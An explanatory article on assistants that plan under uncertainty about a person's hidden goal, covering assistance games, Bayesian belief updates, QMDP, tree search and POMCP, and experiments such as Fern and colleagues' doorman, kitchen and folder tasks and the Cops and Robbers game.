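# Planning under uncertainty about human goals with tree search

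## Helping someone whose goal is hidden: the basic model

Planning under uncertainty about human goals is a way to build assistants, either programs or robots, that must act before they know what a person wants. The assistant holds a probability for each goal the person might have and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act. It chooses its own actions by looking ahead over all the goals that are still plausible. Researchers have made such assistants to open folders on a computer, steer robot arms, build houses in the video game Minecraft and answer requests in ordinary language.

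People rarely state everything they want, so an assistant that waits for a full statement will be too late to help. An assistant that commits to its first guess will often do the wrong thing. It can usually start with the parts of the task that are the same whatever the goal turns out to be. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a Minecraft assistant that can dig a house's foundation while knowing very little about the house, but needs specific information to add the final decorations. The assistant can also ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the dominant way of training language assistants, in which people rate single responses and the model learns to produce highly rated ones, discourages clarifying questions. An assistant that plans over possible goals asks when the answer is worth more than the interruption.

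### States, actions, rewards and the goal

The standard starting point is the Markov decision process, a model of one decision-maker acting over a series of steps. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four components: a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action; and a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The decision-maker tries to collect as much total reward as possible, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

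In a Markov decision process, the decision-maker always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. The decision-maker must infer from the observations which state it is probably in.

The assistant cannot observe one part of the state, the human's goal, written θ. The goal is a parameter of the reward function and determines which outcomes earn reward. It can be as simple as the name of a dish or as complex as a three-dimensional plan of a house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that, for a programming assistant, it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

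A small kitchen problem makes the definitions concrete. It simplifies a cooking task from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a human wants either tomato soup or a sandwich and a robot does not know which. Let the probability of soup be 0.6 and that of a sandwich 0.4. The assistant has four actions:

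- It can serve soup or serve a sandwich. The right dish earns 10, the wrong one costs 10, and either ends the task.
- It can ask the human which dish to make. Asking costs 1, and the answer is right 90% of the time.
- It can wait. Waiting costs 0.2 and reveals nothing.

There is no discounting, and for the moment the assistant may ask only once.

### The assistance game

The human in the kitchen is also making choices, and those choices affect the outcome. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe assistance as a game with two players who share one reward function. Their name for it is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL); later work mostly says "assistance game". The game consists of

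- a set of world states s, which both players can see;
- a set of actions h for the human and a set of actions a for the assistant;
- a transition distribution T(s′ | s, h, a) for the next state s′;
- a set of possible goals θ, of which the human sees the true one and the assistant does not;
- a reward R(s, h, a; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know;
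- a discount factor γ.

At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The assistant's only objective is the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with plain inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot infers a person's reward function from behaviour and might then adopt it as its own. A robot that learned from watching people in the morning that they want coffee might then try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help them. In the game, the robot is rewarded when the human gets the coffee.

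Details vary from paper to paper. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, so the assistant sees the human's move before choosing its own. The goal normally stays the same, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference may change between rounds.

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Finding the best pair is hard because each player's best policy depends on the other's policy. A human who expects the assistant to draw conclusions from seeing them pick up a tomato may pick one up just to send a message, and the assistant should then interpret the action differently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the general point that how the assistant's belief changes after an action depends on the human's entire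 policy. To learn anything from seeing the human pick up a tomato, the assistant needs to know how likely the human was to do so under every possible goal.

### Fixing a human model

The usual way out is to settle the human's policy in advance. The designer assumes a human model, π(h | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action in each state for each goal. The human then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the two-player game turns into a problem with one decision-maker. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. Its dynamics follow directly from the model:

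P(s′, θ′, h | s, θ, a) = π(h | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, h, a) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise.

The human draws an action from the model, the world moves to its next state, and the goal stays the same. The assistant observes the human's action. This is a POMDP, and a policy that solves it is the assistant's best response to that particular human. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the equivalence to Shah and colleagues and call the single-player problem an assistance POMDP. Unlike the full game, this reduction leaves out the possibility that the human adapts to the assistant and deliberately teaches it.

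The designer still has to choose the model. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational human, who tends to pick better actions but does not always pick the best one:

π(h | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, h; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, h′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the human's available actions h′. Q(s, h; θ) is the value of action h to a human with goal θ, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. The parameter β sets how reliably the human chooses well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the human comes close to always taking the best action.

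Suppose the human in the kitchen is about to reach for either a tomato or some bread, and reaches for the tomato with probability 0.7 if the goal is soup and 0.2 if it is a sandwich. With β = 1, these probabilities mean that the tomato is better than the bread by about 0.85 units of value for soup, and worse by about 1.39 for a sandwich. Reaching for the tomato is only weak evidence for soup, since people also reach for the wrong thing or tidy up.

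### Updating the belief

The assistant's belief, b, is its probability distribution over goals. Bayes' rule revises it after each human action:

b′(θ) = π(h | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ π(h | s, θ′) · b(θ′),

with the sum running over all goals θ′. Each goal's old probability is multiplied by the probability that the goal gave to the observed action, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The general POMDP update in Kaelbling and colleagues is longer, because the hidden state there may move between observations. A goal that stays put removes that complication.

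When the human reaches for a tomato, soup gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the sandwich gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing 0.42 by the total, 0.50, raises the belief in soup from 0.6 to 0.84. If the human had reached for the bread instead, the belief in soup would have fallen to 0.36.

These figures depend heavily on the human model. If the designer doubles β without changing the underlying values, the probability of reaching for a tomato becomes about 0.84 for soup and 0.06 for a sandwich, and the same reach raises the belief in soup to about 0.96. At β = 0, the reach would not change the belief. Laidlaw and colleagues found that noisily rational models of this kind predicted the actions of real Minecraft players poorly, so the choice of β and the formula itself are both real sources of error.

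The assistant updates its belief from answers to questions in the same way. If it asks at the start and hears "soup", its belief in soup becomes 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. If it hears "sandwich", the belief drops to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the belief is correctly computed, further detail about past actions and observations adds no information about the present state. In an assistance POMDP, the assistant also needs the visible state, but not a record of how it came about. Suppose the assistant could ask twice, and the human answered "soup" and then "sandwich". The two answers are equally reliable, so they cancel out and the belief returns to 0.6. The assistant then faces the same prospects as one that never asked. Asking lowered its total reward by 2, but nothing it does next can change that.

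A single best guess would not be sufficient in this sense. Soup is the most likely dish whether the assistant gives it a probability of 0.6 or 0.95, but the assistant should behave differently in the two cases.

### Planning over beliefs

Because the belief contains everything relevant from the past, the assistant can treat it as though it were the state. Kaelbling and colleagues call the result a belief MDP. The reward for an action is its average over the goals, weighted by the belief, and the "next state" is the revised belief after whatever the assistant happens to observe. The value of a belief is then

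V(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ],

where ρ(b, a) is the average immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the belief that follows from o. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this reward looks strange at first, since the decision-maker appears to earn something merely for believing that it is in a good state. The average equals the true expected reward only because the belief comes from a correct model of the world. An assistant with a wrong human model loses that guarantee.

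In the kitchen example, serving soup at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and serving a sandwich at once has an expected value of −2. If the assistant asks and then makes whichever dish the human names, it is right 90% of the time. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, minus 1 for the question, which leaves 7, so the assistant should ask.

After the tomato, the belief in soup is 0.84, so serving soup is worth 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 6.8. Asking is still worth 7, since the reliability of the answer has not changed. The assistant should therefore still ask, but the difference is only 0.2. If a second tomato has the same probabilities in the model as the first, it would raise the belief to about 0.95 and the value of serving soup to about 9.

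| What the assistant has seen | Belief in soup | Serve the likelier dish now | Ask once, then serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| The human took bread | 0.36 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| The human took a tomato | 0.84 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| The human took two tomatoes | 0.95 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The last row differs because the assistant is already so confident in soup that it would serve soup even if the answer were "sandwich". Asking would only lower the reward by 1.

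The value of each complete plan changes along a straight line as the belief changes. If b is now the probability of soup, serving soup is worth 20b − 10, serving a sandwich is worth 10 − 20b, and asking and then obeying is worth 7 whatever b is. The best achievable value at each b is the highest of these lines, so the assistant should serve a sandwich when b is below 0.15, ask when it is between 0.15 and 0.85, and serve soup when it is above 0.85. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value function of every POMDP with a finite number of steps is likewise made of flat pieces and is never lower than the value of any plan it is made from. It is highest towards the corners of the belief space, where the decision-maker is nearly certain, and lower in the middle.

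Allowing repeated questions raises the value of the opening position from 7 to about 7.43. The best plan is then to serve soup as soon as the human says "soup", but to ask again after a first "sandwich", because that answer contradicts the initial belief. With repeated questions allowed, the value after the tomato is about 8.11, which makes asking clearly better than acting there too. A well-known example in Kaelbling and colleagues has a similar structure. A decision-maker must open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it, and can listen first at a penalty of 1 each time. When listening is 85% reliable, the best policy is to keep listening until the decision-maker has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. At 65% reliability, the required difference is five.

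### The value of information, and a shortcut that misses it

The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from learning something before acting. At the start, hearing the answer raises the assistant's expected reward from 2 to 8, so the information is worth 6, and asking for it reduces the reward by 1. After the assistant has seen one tomato, the information is worth 1.2, and after two it is worth nothing. Information has value only when it can change what the assistant does, so in the version with a single question, a chance to watch the human reach for one ingredient would add nothing, because the assistant would still ask its question after seeing either a tomato or bread, and would expect a reward of 7 in both cases.

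A POMDP planner does not need a separate rule for any of this. Asking is an ordinary action with a negative reward, and the planner accounts for its benefit through the value of the beliefs that follow. Exact planning over beliefs becomes intractable as problems grow, so many assistants use an approximation called QMDP, which goes back to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995).

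QMDP first solves the problem separately for each possible goal, as if the assistant knew it. It then scores each action by averaging the resulting values, weighted by the belief. The textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* notes that this assumes full knowledge of the state after the first step. The scores may be too high but never too low, and the chapter warns that the method may misjudge actions that gather information. QMDP can work well when the best policy does not give up reward to gather information.

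In the kitchen example, QMDP makes the assistant wait forever. QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal after its next action and can then serve the right dish for a reward of 10. It therefore scores waiting at −0.2 + 10 = 9.8, asking at −1 + 10 = 9, and serving soup at 2, so the assistant waits. Waiting reveals nothing, so the assistant's belief stays the same and it waits again at every step, losing 0.2 each time. Only asking could help it learn the goal, but asking scores lower than waiting because QMDP counts its larger penalty and not the information it provides.

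Even with the tomato as evidence, when the assistant's belief in soup is 0.84, waiting scores 9.8 and serving soup scores 6.8. The assistant would not serve until its belief passed 0.99. If the human keeps acting and each action reveals a little more, an assistant using QMDP will eventually become confident enough to serve, and the loss may be small. But if the human stands still and waits for help, the method fails completely.

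### Monte Carlo tree search, and why hidden goals break it

To look ahead properly, the assistant has to consider what it might do, what the human might do next, and what it should do then. It only needs to do this for beliefs it can reach from its current one, and *Online Belief State Planning*, from the same textbook, notes that these are typically few compared with the whole belief space. In the one-question kitchen there are three: the current 0.6, and the 0.93 or 0.14 that would follow an answer. In larger problems even the reachable beliefs are too many to search in full, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) searches them selectively.

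Ordinary MCTS assumes that the decision-maker knows the state. Suppose the human has said that the dish is soup, and the assistant has to decide what to prepare first. The search builds a tree with the current state at the root, a branch for each action and further states below. It repeats four steps, which *Elastic Monte Carlo Tree Search with State Abstraction for Strategy Game Playing* (2022) describes as follows.

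1. Selection. Starting from the root, the search moves down the existing tree, choosing an action at each state, until it reaches a state with an action it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion. It tries one of those actions and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation. From the new state it plays on with a simple rule, often random moves, for a fixed number of turns or until the task ends.
4. Backpropagation. It passes the resulting score back up the path and updates the totals and visit counts stored there.

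After many repetitions the assistant takes an action that has done well at the root.

Most of the intelligence of the method lies in selection. The search should spend its time on actions that look good, but an action with a poor record after three trials may only have been unlucky. The usual rule, known as UCB (for upper confidence bound), chooses the action with the highest value of

X(s, a) / N(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

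Here X(s, a) is the total score of the simulations that took action a in state s, N(s, a) is their number, and N(s) is the number of visits to the state. The first term is the action's average score. The second is a bonus that is larger for actions with fewer trials, and the constant C sets its scale. Suppose that after 100 simulations, with C = 10, chopping tomatoes has an average of 6 over 80 trials and slicing bread an average of 4 over 20. The bonuses are about 2.4 and 4.8, so the totals are 8.4 and 8.8, and the search tries the bread again. If the bread's average stays at 4, the search returns to the tomatoes after four more trials. Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced this combination of tree search and UCB and showed that it is consistent in Markov decision processes with a finite horizon or with discounting, meaning that its choices approach the best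 ones as the number of simulations grows.

Each simulation requires the reward for an action and the state that comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that an assistance POMDP supplies neither. The reward depends on the goal, which the assistant cannot see, and the next state depends on the human's action, which also depends on the goal. A simulator cannot return a single score for serving soup, because the score is 10 for one goal and −10 for the other. It also cannot simulate the human's next move, because the probability that the human reaches for the tomato is 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the goal.

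The obvious fixes fail. If the search simply assumes the likeliest goal, serving soup is certain to score 10, so there is never a reason to ask. If it runs a separate search for each goal and averages the results, each search is already given the answer to the question, and the averages are the same as QMDP's values of 2 for serving soup, 9 for asking and 9.8 for waiting. If it instead averages the human's behaviour, giving the tomato a probability of 0.5 at every step, the simulated human no longer has a goal. Two tomatoes in a row would then have a probability of 0.25 instead of the true 0.31, and seeing the first tomato would not change the probability of the second.

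A workable search has to draw one goal from the belief for each simulation and keep it as the simulated human's goal throughout, while the simulated assistant chooses actions using only what it has seen so far. POMCP, a form of MCTS for POMDPs, does this by building its tree from histories of actions and observations instead of states.

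## Opening doors and finding folders: the first assistants built on hidden goals

Searching over goals and future actions takes a lot of computation, and some assistants can do nearly as well without it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014; first conference version 2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues worked out when this is possible. Planning for a hidden goal is as hard in the worst case as solving any POMDP, but in a large class of tasks a rule that never looks ahead makes few mistakes. The group built assistants for opening doors in a grid, fetching ingredients in a kitchen and suggesting folders on a computer.

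Earlier assistants had used POMDPs for single tasks. COACH, for example, prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. Its goal was always the same, and the hidden variable was the person's responsiveness. Fern and colleagues wanted a general method in which the designer supplies a model of the task and of the human, and the planner computes how to help.

### Hidden-goal MDPs

Their model is the hidden-goal Markov decision process, or hidden-goal MDP. It is an assistance POMDP with a finite list of goals, in which the human and the assistant take turns for a limited number of steps. The human's policy need not be good, and the assistant can choose to do nothing on its turn. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. With eight possible goals, it faces one of eight MDPs with the same states and has to work out which one.

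In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that this problem is as hard as a general POMDP in the worst case, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. The result holds even when the world is deterministic, because the human's random choices provide enough uncertainty for the proof.

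The proof turns a logic problem into an assistance problem. The logic problem is to decide whether a formula such as this one is true:

for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂).

Deciding whether formulas of this kind are true, with any number of variables, is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the assistance version, the human and the assistant set the variables in order. The human sets each "for every" variable by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets each "there is" variable. Each clause in brackets is a possible goal, and the human secretly picks one at random before starting. The reward is 1 if that clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise.

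In the example, the assistant sees x₁ and sets x₂ to the opposite value. This makes both clauses true, so the reward is always 1. If the assistant had to set x₂ before the coin toss, one result of the toss would make one clause false, and the expected reward would be only 3/4. For longer formulas too, if the formula is true, some policy always earns 1. If it is false, every policy leaves some clause false after some sequence of tosses, and the human may have picked that clause, so the expected reward is below 1. An efficient planner for hidden-goal MDPs would therefore decide these formulas efficiently.

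The human in this construction acts by coin toss, with the same odds under every goal, so the assistant's belief about the goal doesn't change until the reward arrives, when it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such problems "quite pathological". Real people usually do things that make sense for their own goal and not for other goals.

### Help that the human can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli therefore defined a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. Each human action has a matching helper action, such as opening a door that the human would otherwise open. The human's goal determines which actions are acceptable in each state. If the assistant offers an acceptable action, the human takes it and the reward is 1. If it offers anything else, the human ignores the offer and takes an acceptable action, and the reward is 0. The offer has no other effect.

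The model assumes that the human is competent alone, always accepts good help and loses nothing from bad help. Fern and Tadepalli think this fits many programs in which the person has the final say, from autocomplete to Microsoft's Paperclip, which they call "infamous". The Paperclip's reputation is a reason to doubt that people lose nothing from bad help, since they have to read a bad suggestion before they can dismiss it.

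An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted. The regret of any other assistant is the reward it misses by comparison, which here equals the number of offers the human rejects. Minimising expected regret exactly is still PSPACE-complete if the world is random, but a simple rule comes close to the minimum. The assistant keeps track of the goals consistent with everything the human has done, each with its initial probability. It offers the action that is acceptable for the goals with the highest total probability. The rule is myopic, meaning it considers only whether the human will accept the next offer.

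### The bound on mistakes

Let P(θ) be the starting probability of goal θ, C the set of goals still possible, and W the total starting probability of the goals in C. Suppose the assistant offers action h, and the human rejects it and does a instead. Let p be the total starting probability of the goals in C for which h is acceptable. The assistant chose h because no other action had a larger total, so the total for a is at most p. After the rejection, a goal remains possible only if a is acceptable for it and h is not.

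- If p is less than W/2, the remaining goals add up to less than W/2, because a is acceptable for all of them.
- If p is at least W/2, the rejection rules out every goal for which h is acceptable. That leaves at most W − p, which is no more than W/2.

Each rejection therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability. W starts at 1 and never rises, so after n rejections it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal always stays in C, so W is never less than P(θ). It follows that P(θ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, or

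n ≤ log₂(1 / P(θ)).

Averaging over the goals gives

expected rejections ≤ Σ P(θ) log₂(1 / P(θ)) = H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of the starting distribution, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

With eight equally likely goals, the human rejects at most 3 offers, however long the task is. In a task of 100 steps, the human therefore accepts at least 97. With a million equally likely goals, the human rejects at most 19. When the probabilities are uneven, the limit depends on the human's goal. If the goal has a starting probability of 1/2, the human rejects at most one offer, and if it has a starting probability of 1/64, at most six. Suppose three goals have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and eight more have 1/64 each. The expected number of rejections is then at most about 2.1, although a human with one of the rare goals may have to reject six offers.

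No assistant can do much better in every task. Suppose eight equally likely goals lie at the ends of a path that forks three times. The human is equally likely to go either way at each fork, so any assistant is wrong half the time and should expect 1.5 rejections. Fern and colleagues leave open the gap between 1.5 and the upper bound of 3. Fern and Tadepalli find the bound satisfying because a human who told the assistant the goal in the most efficient code would have to convey as much information, which is three yes-or-no answers for eight equally likely goals.

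A designer rarely knows the true distribution of goals. If the assistant uses P′ instead of P, the same argument limits the rejections for each goal to log₂(1 / P′(θ)), and the average becomes

expected rejections ≤ H(P) + KL(P ‖ P′), where KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(θ) log₂(P(θ) / P′(θ)).

The added term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P′ gives too little probability to goals that people really have. Suppose eight goals are equally likely, but the designer gives one of them 1/64 and divides the rest evenly among the other seven. The bound on the average rises only from 3 to about 3.2, but a human who has the neglected goal may now have to reject six offers instead of three. If the designer gives every goal the same probability, the limit is log₂ of the number of goals, whatever the true distribution is. If a goal's starting probability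 is zero, there is no limit on the number of rejections. A later section covers goals missing from the set.

The proof also assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If the human overlooks a good offer even once, the rule permanently removes the true goal from C. The assistants in the experiments instead used Bayes' rule with a noisy human model, which would only lower the goal's probability after such a mistake.

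### Two cases with exact answers

When each goal makes only one action acceptable in each state, the myopic rule maximizes expected reward. In that case the human makes the same move whatever the assistant offers, so the offer cannot change what the assistant learns, and looking ahead would not increase the reward.

If the world is also deterministic, an assistant can quickly compute the smallest number of rejections it can guarantee. It builds a tree of the human's routes to all the goals and gives each point a rank. A goal at the end of a route has rank 0. A fork has the rank of its highest-ranked branch, plus 1 if two branches tie for highest. The rank at the start of the tree is the number of rejections in the worst case.

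Eight goals behind three rounds of even forks have rank 3. Eight goals along a single corridor, each down its own side turning, have rank 1, because the assistant can always offer the way ahead and the human rejects it only once, when turning off. The corridor layout is therefore much easier to help with. The efficient method no longer applies when the human has several equally good actions. Finding the best worst case is then NP-complete, even if the number of such actions has a fixed limit.

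### Choosing actions in practice

The practical assistants could handle tasks outside the helper-action model. After each human action, they used Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann-rational human model to update their belief about the person's goal. In the smaller tasks, they could also adjust the model to each person's habits. They then scored their own actions with QMDP or with rollout, a method that needs less computation.

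To score an action by rollout, the assistant supposes that it takes the action and then never helps again. It simulates the human finishing the task alone for each goal and averages the costs, weighting each goal by how likely it believes that goal to be. With no later help to count on, an action that saves effort looks worth taking now. QMDP instead assumes perfect help from the next step onwards, which makes waiting seem to add little effort.

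Neither method counts what the assistant would learn from an action as part of that action's value. Fern and colleagues argue that this often does not matter, since people pursuing a goal tend to reveal it quickly even if the assistant does nothing. To test this, they compared rollout with sparse sampling, a search that does track future beliefs. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, had proved that a random sample covering a vanishing fraction of the look-ahead tree can be enough to find near-optimal actions.

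The assistant's version works as follows.

1. For each available action, simulate its effect on the world.
2. Draw a goal from the belief and simulate the human's next action under that goal.
3. Update the belief as if the human had really acted that way.
4. Repeat from the new belief until the search reaches its depth limit, then score the position by rollout.
5. Average the results over the samples, taking the best action at each level.

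The search samples a new goal at every level, but from the updated belief, so the simulated human still behaves consistently. Each extra level multiplies the work by the number of actions times the number of samples, which is ten for five actions and two samples.

### Doors and ingredients

Twelve computer science graduate students tested the assistants in two simple computer games. The experimenters assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds partway through, as Fern and colleagues explain in a 2006 workshop version. They counted the actions each student needed with the assistant and compared that number with the fewest a perfect player would need alone. This comparison probably understates the assistants' benefit, since real people do not play perfectly.

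In the doorman game, the human crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold. Each square has four doors, and the human must open one before moving through it. After each human action, the assistant may open a door, which stays open for one step. Opening a wrong door has no penalty, so this is a helper-action MDP. The assistant that used rollout cut the total from 750 actions to 339, an average saving of 55%. A version of QMDP that kept its initial model of the human saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Even that assistant could not have saved every action, because the human always has to open the first door.

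The kitchen game has eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant can open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, and it may take several actions in a row. It cannot pour, because pouring is irreversible, and it cannot put anything back. If it fetches the wrong ingredient, the human has to do extra work to return it, so the entropy bound does not apply. Rollout reduced the total from 3,188 actions to 1,175, saving 64%, while QMDP saved 54%. The QMDP assistant tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others. In the 2007 version, Fern and colleagues were still looking for the reason. The most likely reason is the flaw that made QMDP wait forever in the soup-or-sandwich example.

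In an earlier kitchen with seven recipes, both methods gave savings of only about 40%. Most of those recipes shared the same ingredients, so it was hard to infer the dish from the human's first moves, and the assistant often did nothing rather than risk fetching the wrong thing.

The researchers tested the deeper search only on simulated humans, who followed policies learned from the twelve participants.

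| Planner | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: seconds per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout only | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Depth 2, 1 sample | 58.8% | 0.10 | 62.8% | 0.05 |
| Depth 2, 2 samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| Depth 3, 1 sample | 60.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.17 |
| Depth 3, 2 samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

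In the doorman game, the deepest search saved 8 percentage points more than rollout but took more than 80 times as long. In the kitchen, search made no significant difference. Conditions in the doorman game were also unusually favourable, because the search planned with the exact policy the simulated human followed. Fern and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that it "remains to be seen" whether real people, whom the assistant can model only approximately, would benefit.

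### Finding folders

The third task came from everyday computer use. Bao and Dietterich's *FolderPredictor* describes a program that learns from a person's past file use and suggests folders when the person opens or saves a file. It halved the average number of clicks needed to find a file. In the version Fern and colleagues used for comparison, the program makes three suggestions and opens the first one automatically. The person needs no clicks if that folder is right and one click if either of the others is. However, the program suggests only once and considers only folders the person has used before and the folders above them.

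Fern and colleagues treated the destination folder as the hidden goal. If the person ignores the suggestions and clicks into another folder, the assistant uses that click as evidence about the goal and makes new suggestions. They also allowed any of the 226 folders to be the goal, by mixing the old program's predictions with a uniform distribution. The old predictions get more weight as the person returns more often to familiar folders. The test replayed 810 real requests to open or save a file, with a simulated human who accepted any suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise took the best route. The table gives the average number of clicks per request.

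| Folders considered | Suggest once | Suggest again after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Those used before and the folders above them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All 226 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Windows' default behaviour needed about 2.6 clicks. Most of the improvement therefore came from the old program's predictions, which gave the assistant a good starting distribution. New suggestions after each click helped more when every folder was a possible goal. This is as expected, because an assistant that has ruled out an unfamiliar folder can make little use of clicks towards it.

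*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance – Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006) reports an earlier test in which the larger set of goals also had a drawback. The new assistant never needed more than six clicks, while the old program sometimes did. But the old program's first suggestion was right more often, because it used information about the person's current task and considered fewer folders.

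### When shallow planning is enough

In all three tasks the human keeps working whether or not the assistant helps, and most of what they do gives evidence about their goal. The assistant's own actions therefore have little effect on how much it learns. Mistakes also do little harm, since a wrong door or folder carries no penalty and the human can put a wrong ingredient back. So the assistant has little reason to give up reward now to know more later.

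People's actions are less reliable evidence of their goals when they are exploring. If someone opens one door after another because they don't know where the flour is, an assistant that assumes they know will treat each door as a clue to the recipe. *Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* lists this as an unsolved problem, along with people changing their goal midway. After a change, the assistant is slow to correct its belief about the goal because all the earlier evidence still counts towards the old one.

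None of the assistants could ask a question. Fern and colleagues expected a little look-ahead to be enough to handle questions, but whether it is enough also depends on how the search scores the positions where it stops. The human who stands still and waits for soup or a sandwich is an example, assuming that getting no dish is worth 0. With rollout scores, a one-step search values asking at 7, serving soup at 2 and waiting at 1.8, so the assistant asks. With QMDP scores, the same search values waiting at 9.6 and asking at 8.8, so the assistant keeps waiting.

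## Cops and Robbers: tree search over a partner's intention

In the computer game Cops and Robbers, a human and an assistant play two cops in a maze of corridors and one-way doors. It takes both cops to overpower a robber, and the assistant doesn't know which robber the human has chosen. If it follows the wrong one through a one-way door, it may have to go around most of the maze to get back. Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez built an assistant for this game in *POMCoP* (2012). *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (Macindoe, 2013) extended the work to larger maps and two more games.

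The cops take turns, and then the robbers move. A robber runs away from any cop within two squares. On its turn the assistant can step in one of four directions, pass, or ask the human which robber to chase. Asking uses up the assistant's turn, and replying uses up the human's.

### CAPIR: tracking a goal that may change

Macindoe set out to improve on *CAPIR*, a planner that Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) tested on a similar game, Collaborative Ghostbuster. The human plays a shepherd who shoots ghosts, and the assistant plays a dog that rounds them up. In a maze with 100 free squares, two players and three ghosts can stand in 100⁵, or ten billion, arrangements. CAPIR instead solves separate problems, each with a million arrangements, for the individual ghosts, and treats the ghost the human is chasing as the hidden goal.

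That goal can change during the game. Before each update by Bayes' rule, the program shifts some of its belief in each ghost to the others. In one example, the human stays with the same ghost with probability 0.8. If there are two ghosts and the belief in one of them is 0.95, the shift lowers it to 0.77 before the update for the next move. Older evidence therefore counts for less, which deals with the slow recovery from a change of goal that Fern and colleagues had listed as unsolved.

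CAPIR chooses actions by QMDP, so it never acts to learn the goal. Twenty graduate students played each of five levels twice, once with the program as the dog and once with an expert from the research team, without knowing which was which. On the three simplest levels, they rated the program at least as highly as the expert more than half the time. The fourth level had a route on which the human could be heading for any of three ghosts, and the program took several turns to identify the right one. On the fifth, which was larger but less ambiguous, games with the program lasted only 4.3% longer than games with the expert.

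### How POMCP searches

The assistant in Cops and Robbers uses POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). Silver and Veness introduced POMCP in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* for problems in which even one exact belief update takes too long, including a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. For an assistant, the state includes the human's goal, and the simulator includes the human model.

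Each node of the search tree represents a history. It stores how often simulations have visited it, their average score, and the sampled states that passed through it. One simulation works as follows.

1. Draw a particle from the current belief. It fixes everyone's position and the human's target, for example the red robber.
2. At each history in the tree, pick an action that the search has not yet tried. If there is none, choose by the UCB rule, using the averages and visit counts stored for histories instead of states.
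3. Simulate that action, draw the human's reply from the model for someone chasing red, and move the robbers. What the assistant would see leads to the next history.
4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it and play on with a simple rollout rule. In Macindoe's version, moves towards the sampled target were twice as likely as others.
5. Add up the discounted rewards and update the averages and counts along the path.

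Because the nodes are histories, a simulation with red as the target and one with cyan as the target can pass through the same nodes until the human's moves differ.

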